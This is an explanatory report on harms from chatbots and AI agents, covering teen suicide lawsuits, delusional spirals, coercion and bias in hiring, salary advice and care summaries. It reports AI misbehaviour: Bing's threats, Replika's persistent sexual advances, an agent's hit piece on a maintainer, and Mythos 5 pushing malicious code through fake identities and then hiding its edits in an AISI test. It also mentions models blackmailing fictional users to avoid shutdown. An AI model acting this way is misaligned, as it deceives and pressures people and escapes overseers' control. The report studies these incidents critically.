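By October 2025, families of teenagers had filed six suits against Character.AI and OpenAI. A year later, plaintiffs filed 13 complaints against OpenAI in two days, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. Florida had already sued in June. By December 2026, a San Francisco judge was overseeing 33 of the private cases together, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026).

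One of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, led him to believe that life was suffering, and continued the conversation after he asked whether he should kill himself. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Those words are common in philosophy and harmless in themselves. The alleged response to his explicit question about suicide is more serious, and it came months after OpenAI announced better safeguards.

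Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the Habib family, says he had no history of mental illness. Its other new clients include Mariah Hill, who wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, and Garrett Works, who wanted a reliable source of information. Both allege that months of conversation with a chatbot led to psychosis, from which they are recovering. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a separate suit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt.

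The similarity of these stories is weaker evidence than it appears. A few legal groups filed many of the suits and chose which clients to represent. The eight states have the same outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the states' complaints. OpenAI asks the public to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

### How a long conversation might do harm

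After hundreds of messages, most of the text a model takes in before each reply may be a shared story in which the user is a prophet or the target of a conspiracy. The model can then be more likely to continue the story than to question it. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

Starting a new chat normally clears the story from the chatbot's input, but a memory feature can bring it back by adding details from earlier chats. To the user, the chatbot then seems to be the same confidant every day. If it agrees with him while his family argues, he may spend more time with it and less with them, and hear fewer objections.

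The best direct evidence of this process comes from Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users who reported psychological harm. They wrote 28 labels for what users and chatbots did, applied them with a language model, and checked a sample against their own judgments. The model agreed with the majority human judgment 78% of the time.

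More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5% the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or his ideas, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in the conversation may turn to romance.

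These logs show in detail what happened to 19 people, but Moore and colleagues had no logs from heavy users who came to no harm, so they could not tell whether the chatbots' behaviour was unusual. Most of the messages came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced as ChatGPT's standard model. But *DelusionEval* (2026), a test built from the transcripts of 18 users who reported delusional spirals, found that current chatbots still show the behaviours typical of these spirals.

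### From percentages to people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentage of users who show signs of a crisis in a given week. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) converts two of these percentages into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported at the time. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new percentages, so the last column assumes the percentages stayed the same.

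| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would not give a reliable yearly total either, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

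The estimates are also sensitive to small errors in detection. If 1,000 of every million users are in crisis, and the software finds 900 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, it will flag 999 people by mistake, more than it flags correctly. OpenAI warns that it accepts some false positives, and its system must also miss people who hide their distress.

Even a perfect count of ChatGPT users in crisis would not show how many are in crisis because of it. The World Health Organization's estimates imply that about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users died by suicide at that rate, there would be about 72,000 deaths a year, or roughly 1,400 a week, even if the product had no effect on anyone. Its users are not a random sample of the world's population, so the true figure could be well above or below this. But some of those who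 died would certainly have discussed suicide with the chatbot, and their families would find the logs.

By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year. Neither change would stand out in national statistics, and we couldn't tell which was happening from a few dozen lawsuits or a few dozen grateful users.

### How chatbots respond to people in crisis

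In a 2025 study, researchers led by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. ChatGPT and Claude generally answered the safest questions and refused the most dangerous ones, but all three chatbots were inconsistent on those in between. A person in distress may well ask that kind of question, perhaps more than once.

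OpenAI's own tests use longer and harder conversations. Its October 2025 model gave acceptable replies in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the version released that August. For psychosis, mania and related problems, the figure rose from 27% to 92%. The company also estimated that its newest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations. OpenAI wrote the standards and did much of the grading with its own software, and its clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, 27% is a very low score for OpenAI to report for a model that the public had been using two months earlier.

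The error rates do not apply to ordinary use, because OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong. Moore and colleagues examined logs of real conversations and confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. It did worse with 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging violence in only 16.7%. The paper gives both 17% and 33.3% for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, but even at the lower figure, it encouraged violence about as often as it discouraged it.

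These percentages describe a few dozen messages from people who came forward because something had gone wrong. We can conclude from these messages that dangerous replies reached people in crisis, but we can't estimate how often this happens across hundreds of millions of users.

### Does heavy use make people lonelier?

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in 2025 with 981 adults, who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. At the end, the participants who had used ChatGPT most were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

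The researchers randomised the voice and the topics, but participants chose how long to chat. Lonely people may have chatted longer, so the link between use and loneliness does not prove that chatbots cause loneliness, though news reports often treat it as proof. The randomised comparisons gave mixed results. Voice seemed to help with loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT left the average participant better or worse off.

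### Clinical evidence on delusions

Journalists often call these cases "AI psychosis", but the term is not a recognised diagnosis. Most reports describe delusions, meaning false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence, without the hallucinations or disordered thinking that psychosis can also involve.

*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, the largest clinical search so far, covered the records of more than 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. The researchers searched for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT", and read the 181 notes they found about 126 patients. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients, most often worse delusions (11 patients). Other notes described patients using chatbots for companionship, information about their illness or practical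 tasks.

Thirty-eight patients in 54,000 is about one in 1,400, but this is not a rate of harm. A chatbot appears in the notes only if the patient mentions it and the clinician writes it down, so the search probably missed many cases. The rise in such entries could reflect more harm, more chatbot use or more doctors asking about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist behind the study, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. His warning is sensible advice for these patients, because they lose little by avoiding chatbots and a relapse can be devastating, but it requires less evidence than a finding that chatbots cause relapses.

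Two case reports show how hard it is to isolate the chatbot's role. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors considered the chatbot one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour and treatment, not the main cause. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media contained coded messages for him. He was already ill when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot, so it cannot have started the illness, but it might have made his delusions harder to treat.

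In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), clinicians at King's College London analysed 185 reports about people's experiences with chatbots, which a support group, the Human Line Project, had collected online. People wrote 95 of the reports about themselves, and relatives, partners and friends wrote most of the rest. The clinicians found delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. The most common belief was that the AI was conscious. Four reports described a death by suicide.

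In 44.9% of the reports, the person seemed to have developed a new mental illness, which suggests that chatbots may harm people who were previously well. This is the most worrying finding but also one of the least reliable, because the clinicians agreed poorly on which cases qualified. Only 8.9% of the reports written about someone else mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but the form for those reports had no question about one. Among people writing about themselves, 54.7% had a diagnosis. Many of the people who seemed healthy before they used a chatbot may therefore have had a psychiatric history that nobody recorded.

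Only 86 reports gave a date for when the harm began, usually between April and September 2025. This fits the suspected mechanism, since OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o and expanded ChatGPT's memory in April. However, ChatGPT was growing quickly, and the survey opened that August, when people would have remembered recent cases best. Morrin and colleagues say their data cannot show how common such harm is or what caused it. Their findings also do not independently confirm those of Moore and colleagues, who recruited some participants through the same support group.

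### Evidence that chatbots help

The most rigorous evidence of benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of an eating disorder to use it for four weeks or to join a waiting list. The Therabot group improved significantly more, and their depression symptoms fell by about half on average. Because the assignment was random, differences in the patients' histories are unlikely to explain the result.

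The trial refutes the broad claim that emotional conversation with a machine is bad for vulnerable people. It does not show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, because the comparison group got no treatment from the researchers. Its results also can't be assumed to hold for ChatGPT or Character.AI, because clinicians helped write Therabot's training material, and staff monitored the conversations and could step in. The trial suggests that this kind of design and supervision matters a great deal.

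Some users also credit a general companion chatbot with saving their lives. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 reported that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These reports have the same weakness as those in the King's College study, because the respondents had chosen to use the product and nobody can check what they would have done without it. The two sets of reports therefore deserve similar weight. The benefit is at least plausible, since talking about suicidal thoughts can help people, and the chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs acknowledged the user's painful feelings in about two-thirds of cases.

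A chatbot could help many people and still contribute to some deaths. Even if it prevented more deaths than it contributed to, a careful company might have been able to prevent the harmful replies, and the chatbot's overall record would not comfort the families of the people it harmed.

### Separating harm from selection

People who are already ill or lonely may turn to chatbots more than others do. To separate the chatbot's effect from this selection, researchers need to vary its behaviour across similar groups of users. A company could give randomly chosen users shorter sessions, no memory between chats or a less agreeable model, then compare their sleep, social contact and symptoms with those of other users over several months. Companies already test product changes this way, and both groups could keep the safeguards against suicide.

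Deaths are too rare for most trials to measure. If the usual rate is 9 per 100,000 a year, researchers would need to follow roughly 260,000 people in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling. OpenAI has enough users, but it would also need death records, and no ethics committee should let it withhold a promising safeguard just to count deaths. Trials will therefore have to measure earlier signs, such as worsening delusions or emergency visits.

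If OpenAI introduced memory to some countries or subscribers before others, researchers could also check whether psychiatric emergencies rose first among those who got it first. The sycophantic GPT-4o update is less useful to study, because the company began withdrawing it after three days and many of these harms seem to develop over months.

Researchers could use health registers to find out whether the illness or the heavy use came first. They could recruit people before they become heavy users, record their symptoms and chatbot use every month, and follow their medical records with their consent. They could also compare a patient's use in the week before a crisis with the same patient's use in calmer weeks. This would rule out differences in personality or family history as explanations, but the patient might still have chatted more because he was already getting worse. To test that, researchers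 would need the timing of each symptom and the text of each reply, and companies hold most of the text.

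## Coercion: threats and pressure from language systems

Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to leave them worse off if they refuse, whereas the chatbots in those lawsuits allegedly did harm by being too agreeable. *Coercion*, an encyclopedia entry by Kiener, defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, and distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation. A chatbot cannot use force, so it can coerce only through threats.

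Unlike manipulation, a threat works only if its target understands it. When the airline's chatbot tells a customer that it will cancel her booking unless she buys an upgrade, she knows what is happening, and she may think clearly and still decide that paying is her best option. Kiener notes that coercion makes consent invalid, so she has not freely agreed to pay. A companion that pleads with a user not to leave may be using guilt, but it coerces him only if it threatens a consequence.

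### Threats, offers and bluffs

Most recent theories of coercion build on a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, these theories typically compare the target's position after a proposal with her position before it, called the baseline. A threat would leave her below the baseline if she refused, whereas an offer would leave her above it if she accepted.

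Whether a statement is a threat can depend on the choice of baseline. "Pay or we cancel" is a threat to an airline customer who has already paid for her seat, because the airline owes her the flight, but it is an ordinary reminder to one who has only reserved a seat. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer explained such cases with a moral baseline, based on what the target is entitled to. *Notes to Coercion*, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that he accepted several baselines and chose between them according to what was at issue.

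Suppose a chatbot threatens to cancel a booking but has no access to the booking system. *Coercion* (2026), a handout on Nozick for an ethics course, treats a successful bluff as coercion, even though the bluffer can't carry out the threat. A robber who gets a wallet by using a toy gun is an example. *Coercion as enforcement* defends an older approach, which ties coercion to force and similar powers, or to threats based on them. Under this approach, a chatbot that can only produce text would rarely count as coercive.

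The older approach helps explain why states and armed gangs can coerce people so reliably. For harm to a user, the bluff view makes more sense, because the customer loses the same money whether or not the chatbot could have cancelled her flight. But her belief alone is not enough. If she misreads a routine reminder as a threat, the airline has frightened her without coercing her. On Nozick's account, somebody must also make the threat in order to change what she does, which raises the same difficulty about intent as deception. A functional definition could avoid this difficulty by counting a system as coercive if it regularly generates threats that help it get people to comply.

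### The law of true threats

American law allows the state to punish true threats of violence, but only with proof about the speaker's state of mind. In the leading case, *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), Colorado had convicted Billy Counterman of stalking the musician Coles Whalen through online messages. Its courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state must also prove that the speaker had some understanding of their threatening nature. Proof of recklessness is enough, meaning the speaker "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would view his messages as threatening violence (quoted in MTSU's *Counterman v. Colorado*).

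This test is hard to apply to a machine because a court has no accepted way to establish that a model consciously disregarded anything. The court could apply the test to the developer instead, but as in the libel cases, nobody at the company reads a message before the user does. The company would look more reckless if it had ignored complaints about similar threats.

The reasons for the test also apply only partly to language models. Requiring awareness protects people who do not realise how their words sound, and it keeps others from censoring themselves for fear of prosecution. That fear would not affect a model, but it might lead the developer to block every violent scene in a user's crime novel, so some risk to lawful speech would remain.

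Many of the threats a language system might make, such as revealing a secret or complaining to an employer, fall outside the category because they involve no violence. Extortion laws may cover them, but those laws also usually require proof of intent.

### Bing in 2023

The most famous threats from a chatbot are weak evidence of coercion. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users, some of whom soon posted alarming replies. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had published the chatbot's confidential instructions. When he asked what it thought of him, it replied that its rules were more important than not harming him, and that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, posted a video of the chatbot threatening to blackmail, hack and expose him, then deleting its message. Microsoft said long conversations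 had confused the model and limited each one to five turns.

Like a coercive threat, the reply to von Hagen made harm conditional on something he might do. But the chatbot could only search the web and write text, many users were deliberately provoking it, and neither man is known to have done anything because of the threats. This was attempted coercion at most, and Microsoft replaced that version long ago.

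### Sexual pressure from Replika

The evidence about the companion app Replika comes from many more people, but it concerns harassment more than threats. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced sexual harassment*, collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika posted on the US Google Play Store from September 2017 to October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews, then used software to select the 35,105 with negative sentiment. A language model flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Human readers rejected 240, leaving 800.

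In 177 of the 800 reviews, users complained that the chatbot persisted with sexual behaviour despite their objections. Another 106 described unwanted sexual pictures or requests for photos, and 85 reported that safety measures such as stop phrases and relationship settings had failed. In 21 reviews, the writers said they were minors.

Namvarpour and colleagues found 93 reviews of Replika that described romantic or sexual approaches leading to a request for payment. Some users received a blurred picture and then an advertisement for the premium plan. The researchers include pressure from paywalls in their definition of sexual coercion, but by Nozick's test this is usually an unwanted offer, because a user who does not pay loses nothing she had before. It would be closer to coercion if the app kept making advances until she paid for them to stop, since she was entitled to be left alone. Some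 users chose a paid setting such as "sibling" partly to avoid advances and complained that the advances continued, but the reviews do not establish that Replika demanded money to stop them.

A few reviews describe messages that were more like threats. One user lost sleep after the chatbot said it would chase them, and others believed its claims to be watching through their cameras. Those claims were probably hallucinations, but someone who believes them has reason to be afraid. But the quoted messages include no demand that the user had to meet to avoid harm, so they are better described as intimidation than as coercion.

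The reviews cannot show how common this was. People with complaints are more likely to write reviews, and the researchers had no chat logs to check them against. But excluding reviews longer than 68 tokens may have removed the most detailed accounts, and the model may have missed complaints that nobody rechecked. The monthly share of reviews complaining of harassment peaked at 2.97%, around the time the app introduced erotic selfies for male characters in December 2022. It fell significantly after the company restricted sexual features in 2023, which suggests the company had considerable control over the problem.

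### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent apparently tried to damage a man's reputation because he had rejected its code. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. As Willison (2026) describes, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request. The task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of "gatekeeping" and claimed he had rejected the code only because an AI had written it.

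The account seems to have belonged to an agent called MJ Rathbun, running on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model broad permissions and tools. The post was public, so its wording is not in doubt, but who wrote it is less certain. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and notes that many posters on a social network for agents were clearly people. Someone may have told the agent to write the post, or written it themselves.

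Sources also disagree about why the agent published the post. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) says it was meant to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. Actuarial Review's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution* calls it retribution. Retribution seems the safer description, because the agent did the damage without first threatening to do it. The case for calling it coercion would be much stronger if the agent had offered to delete the post in return for Shambaugh accepting its code. The post could still put pressure on other maintainers, who may now expect the same treatment when they reject an agent's work.

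The news site Ars Technica then accidentally added to the damage. Its article about the attack attributed to Shambaugh several quotations that he had never said or written, and the site admitted that AI had fabricated them. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that the reporters had used a chatbot that invented plausible quotes because it could not open his blog, which blocks AI systems.

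### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The best-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in July 2026 of a cybersecurity challenge that required agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

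In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It then created fake identities and used them to pressure a human maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In some runs, mistaken instructions also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. This explains part of the agents' behaviour, but they also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

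Anthropic judged the episode more harshly over time. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company stressed the need to discuss how to evaluate such agents safely. By October, it was calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment", according to Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the company also called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

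This case is better described as dishonesty than coercion. A fake account that vouches for bad code deceives the maintainer about who supports it, but the published reports describe no threat to leave him worse off if he refused. The case is still relevant to coercion because the agent kept pressing a person who had the power to stop it. Anthropic later replayed the episode without real internet access. According to Bot Mutiny, when the replay began partway through the attack, the model stopped on its own only 2% of the time, and 5% when edits made clear that the developers were real. Telling such an agent that it was dealing with a real person would therefore rarely have stopped it.

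The institute's researchers also found behaviour that would look reckless in a person. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulations the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The model also often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. But its answer to a separate question does not show that it took the risk into account while attacking, and *Counterman* would not apply anyway without a threat of violence.

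### Agents with the means to act

Coercion is the least documented of the five harms. Bing generated threats without any known effect, the Replika reviews mostly describe harassment, Shambaugh suffered an attack without a prior threat, and Mythos 5 used deception. None of these cases documents a person giving in to a language system's threat. It may still have happened, since someone who pays to keep a secret has good reason not to tell a journalist. In simulated tests, models have blackmailed fictional users to avoid being shut down, but Lynch and colleagues caution that such experiments are not real incidents. The experiments also do not show how often an agent would blackmail a real person in ordinary use.

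Agents could change this record because they can act as well as write. Bing had no means of exposing Lazar, but an agent with access to someone's email and permission to publish could carry out a similar threat, so the target would have more reason to believe it. The Shambaugh and AISI cases suggest that agents can already look up information about a person, publish an attack and keep pressing after a refusal. To coerce someone, an agent would only have to threaten the harm first and offer to hold back if the person complied.

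The people at risk would often not be users. A software maintainer, a forum moderator or an insurance clerk can block an agent's task by refusing a request, and may never have agreed to deal with an AI. The maintainer in the AISI test caught the malicious code, but AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Companies can reduce the danger without predicting every threat an agent might write. They can require a person's approval before the agent publishes a post or contacts a stranger, and they can monitor its actions as they happen. AISI's general security monitoring detected the unusual traffic only after the agent had begun acting against real people, and the institute is now adding live monitoring that can block such actions. These controls also matter for legal responsibility, because a developer can know beforehand whether it has given an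 agent the means to carry out a threat, even if it does not foresee the exact words.

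## Discrimination: unequal treatment in generated language

A person who receives a worse answer than somebody else usually does not know it. The airline customer who gets a smaller voucher because she writes in a dialect sees only a polite reply and an offer. Most of the good evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers change one detail about a person and compare the results.

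### Three harms with one name

Demeaning output insults or stereotypes a group, as when a chatbot praises Hitler. Anyone who reads it can see the problem, even if nobody loses a job or a voucher because of it.

Worse service means that members of a group get less useful answers than other people. The smaller voucher and advice to ask for a lower salary are examples.

Biased text can also influence a decision about someone. If a summary of a patient's records leaves out her diagnoses, the official who reads it may give her less care. She may never see the summary or learn that software wrote it.

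*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) uses other researchers' terms for part of this distinction. Representational harm is unfair language about a group, and allocational harm occurs when bias affects what people receive. A system can avoid one and still cause the other. For example, a chatbot that never insults women may still give them worse advice.

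### Treatment and impact

US employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a seemingly neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification.

Suppose the airline screens job applicants with a language model. Of 100 men and 100 women who apply, the model advances 60 men and 40 women. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The ratio is 40 ÷ 60, or 67%, which is a warning sign. To meet the rule, the model would have had to advance at least 48 women.

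The model may have produced this gap without any information about the applicants' sex. It might favour people with no breaks in employment, and more of the women might have taken time off to raise children. The airline could still defend itself by proving that unbroken employment was necessary for the job. The rule is also unreliable for small numbers of applicants. If the model advanced six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio would be the same, but advancing one more woman and one fewer man would eliminate the gap.

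Disparate treatment claims normally require proof of intent, which is as hard to find in a language model in discrimination cases as in deception cases. Disparate impact claims avoid that problem because they are based on results.

Researchers usually test for something closer to disparate treatment. They give a model two résumés that differ only in the name and check whether its answer changes. This isolates the effect of the name but cannot reveal a penalty for career breaks, because both résumés contain the same breaks. A screening tool could pass every such test and still fail the four-fifths rule.

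### Judging people by their dialect

The best-known experiment on dialect appears in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, which Valentin Hofmann and colleagues published in 2024. They gave language models short texts in African American English or standard English and, without mentioning race, asked the models to judge the writers. In one test, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant based only on a text. They convicted about 69% of the defendants who used African American English and 62% of those who used standard English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty for about 28% of the first group and 23% of the second.

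The same models described African Americans comparatively favourably when a prompt mentioned race. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), this contrast was especially pronounced in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models trained with human feedback. People rating answers can easily spot an insult but will not notice a harsher judgment without seeing the same text in another dialect, so this training may have removed only the visible form of the bias.

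No court decides cases this way, and those models are now several generations old, so the conviction rates are mainly of historical interest. Later research found a related problem in the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested these models on African American Language, a broader term for the same variety. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics*, they were 4% less accurate on average with such texts, often scored them lower, and steered conversations towards mainstream English.

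A 4% loss of accuracy is small, but a developer may use one reward model to shape millions of answers. A reply in standard English is less clearly worse service. Some users who write in a dialect may prefer it, and a chatbot that imitated their dialect could seem to be mocking them. A smaller voucher would be much easier to call discrimination.

### Résumé audits

Newer models do not consistently favour White men. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They created four pairs of fictional candidates for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone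 interview.

The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. It advanced only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, and gave both the same answer in the other 94% of pairs. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap.

The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, but 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

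Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected a bias in the text the models learned from, then moved closer to neutrality. Their results fit that explanation but do not test it, and they had only one model from 2023. An earlier study by Veldanda and others found no detectable race or gender bias in a few models, but it used real résumés that also differed in education and experience, which could have hidden an effect. A preference for Black or female candidates does not solve the problem, because US employment law also protects White applicants and men.

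For comparison, a field experiment that sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies found that employers favoured White names by 1.6 points. But the same gap in points can matter more when few people succeed. In a 2004 experiment, employers called back about 9.7% of applicants with White names and 6.5% of those with Black names. The gap is 3.2 points, but the lower rate is 67% of the higher one, as in the airline example. If a model advanced 63.2% of one group and 60% of the other, the gap would be the same, but the lower rate would be 95% of the higher one.

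The audit also greatly simplifies hiring. The models saw a job title and a few details about the post, not a full description, and judged candidates one at a time, whereas many employers want a ranking. If a recruiter reads only the top ten of 500 applications, a small difference in scores could exclude someone who would have received a "yes" in the experiment.

### Salary advice

Some of the same models give women worse advice about pay. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent models 86,000 queries asking for help preparing job candidates for negotiations. The candidates differed only in gender, which the researchers indicated through first names and pronouns in the main experiment.

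All four models in that experiment recommended higher salary targets for men. The average gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. In an earlier experiment with open-ended questions, recommendations for men were $2,408 higher on average.

The models also suggested that women and men negotiate for different things. In the open-ended experiment, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, while 61% of the mentions of stock options or other equity were in advice to men. The queries did not mention children or family plans. In the main experiment, the priorities the models suggested closely matched those that 500 American adults associated with a traditional caregiver or breadwinner.

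Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini appear in both this study and the résumé audit. Llama favoured women when used as a recruiter and the other two showed no gender gap, but all three advised women to ask for less than men when used as career advisers. An employer or regulator therefore can't assume from a hiring test that a model treats men and women equally in other tasks.

Nobody in the study acted on the advice, so the study does not show how much money women would lose. A woman who had already researched the market might ignore a low suggestion, but one who had not would have no reason to be suspicious, since the chatbot would appear to be tailoring its advice to her.

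Not all tailoring is discriminatory. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's median recommendation differed by $25,000 depending on whether the new employee or the employer was asking. People on opposite sides of a negotiation should get different advice. Likewise, a user who says she wants more time with her children may benefit from advice about flexible hours, but a user's first name is not a reason to change the advice.

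### Care notes that play down women's needs

Rickman studied text that officials could use to decide how much help people receive. He took 617 descriptions of older people's needs, written by social workers for a London local authority, and created a version of each with only the person's gender changed. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings.

When Google's Gemma, released in 2024, summarized otherwise identical notes about men and women, it described the men's health problems more often and more directly. Its summaries used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair, Gemma wrote that the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and that the woman had "subsequent health complications". Invented diagnoses were extremely rare, so the main problem was that Gemma left out details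 about women.

In a system that allocates care by need, a blunter description may bring someone more help. Automated tests rated the tone of Gemma's summaries of men as more negative. That would suggest bias against men if the concern were demeaning language, but it could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about who would get more care.

Meta's Llama 3, also from 2024, showed no gender difference in word use or in the topics it covered. This is evidence that a model can summarise such notes without this bias. A local authority could test several models on its own records and choose the fairest.

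Rickman did not measure whether anyone received less care. A face-to-face assessment might correct a poor summary, but the first impression could still affect how urgently a manager responds. The notes were also short and came from one authority, and both models are now old.

The wider medical literature may exaggerate how common such bias is. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that 15 of 16 studies (94%) found gender bias. Researchers tend to test for bias where they expect to find it, and a study that finds none may be harder to publish. The review therefore shows that bias appears in many models and tasks, but not that 94% of medical systems are biased.

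### Grok's antisemitic posts

When a system publishes demeaning output, people can identify it without a paired experiment. On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler".

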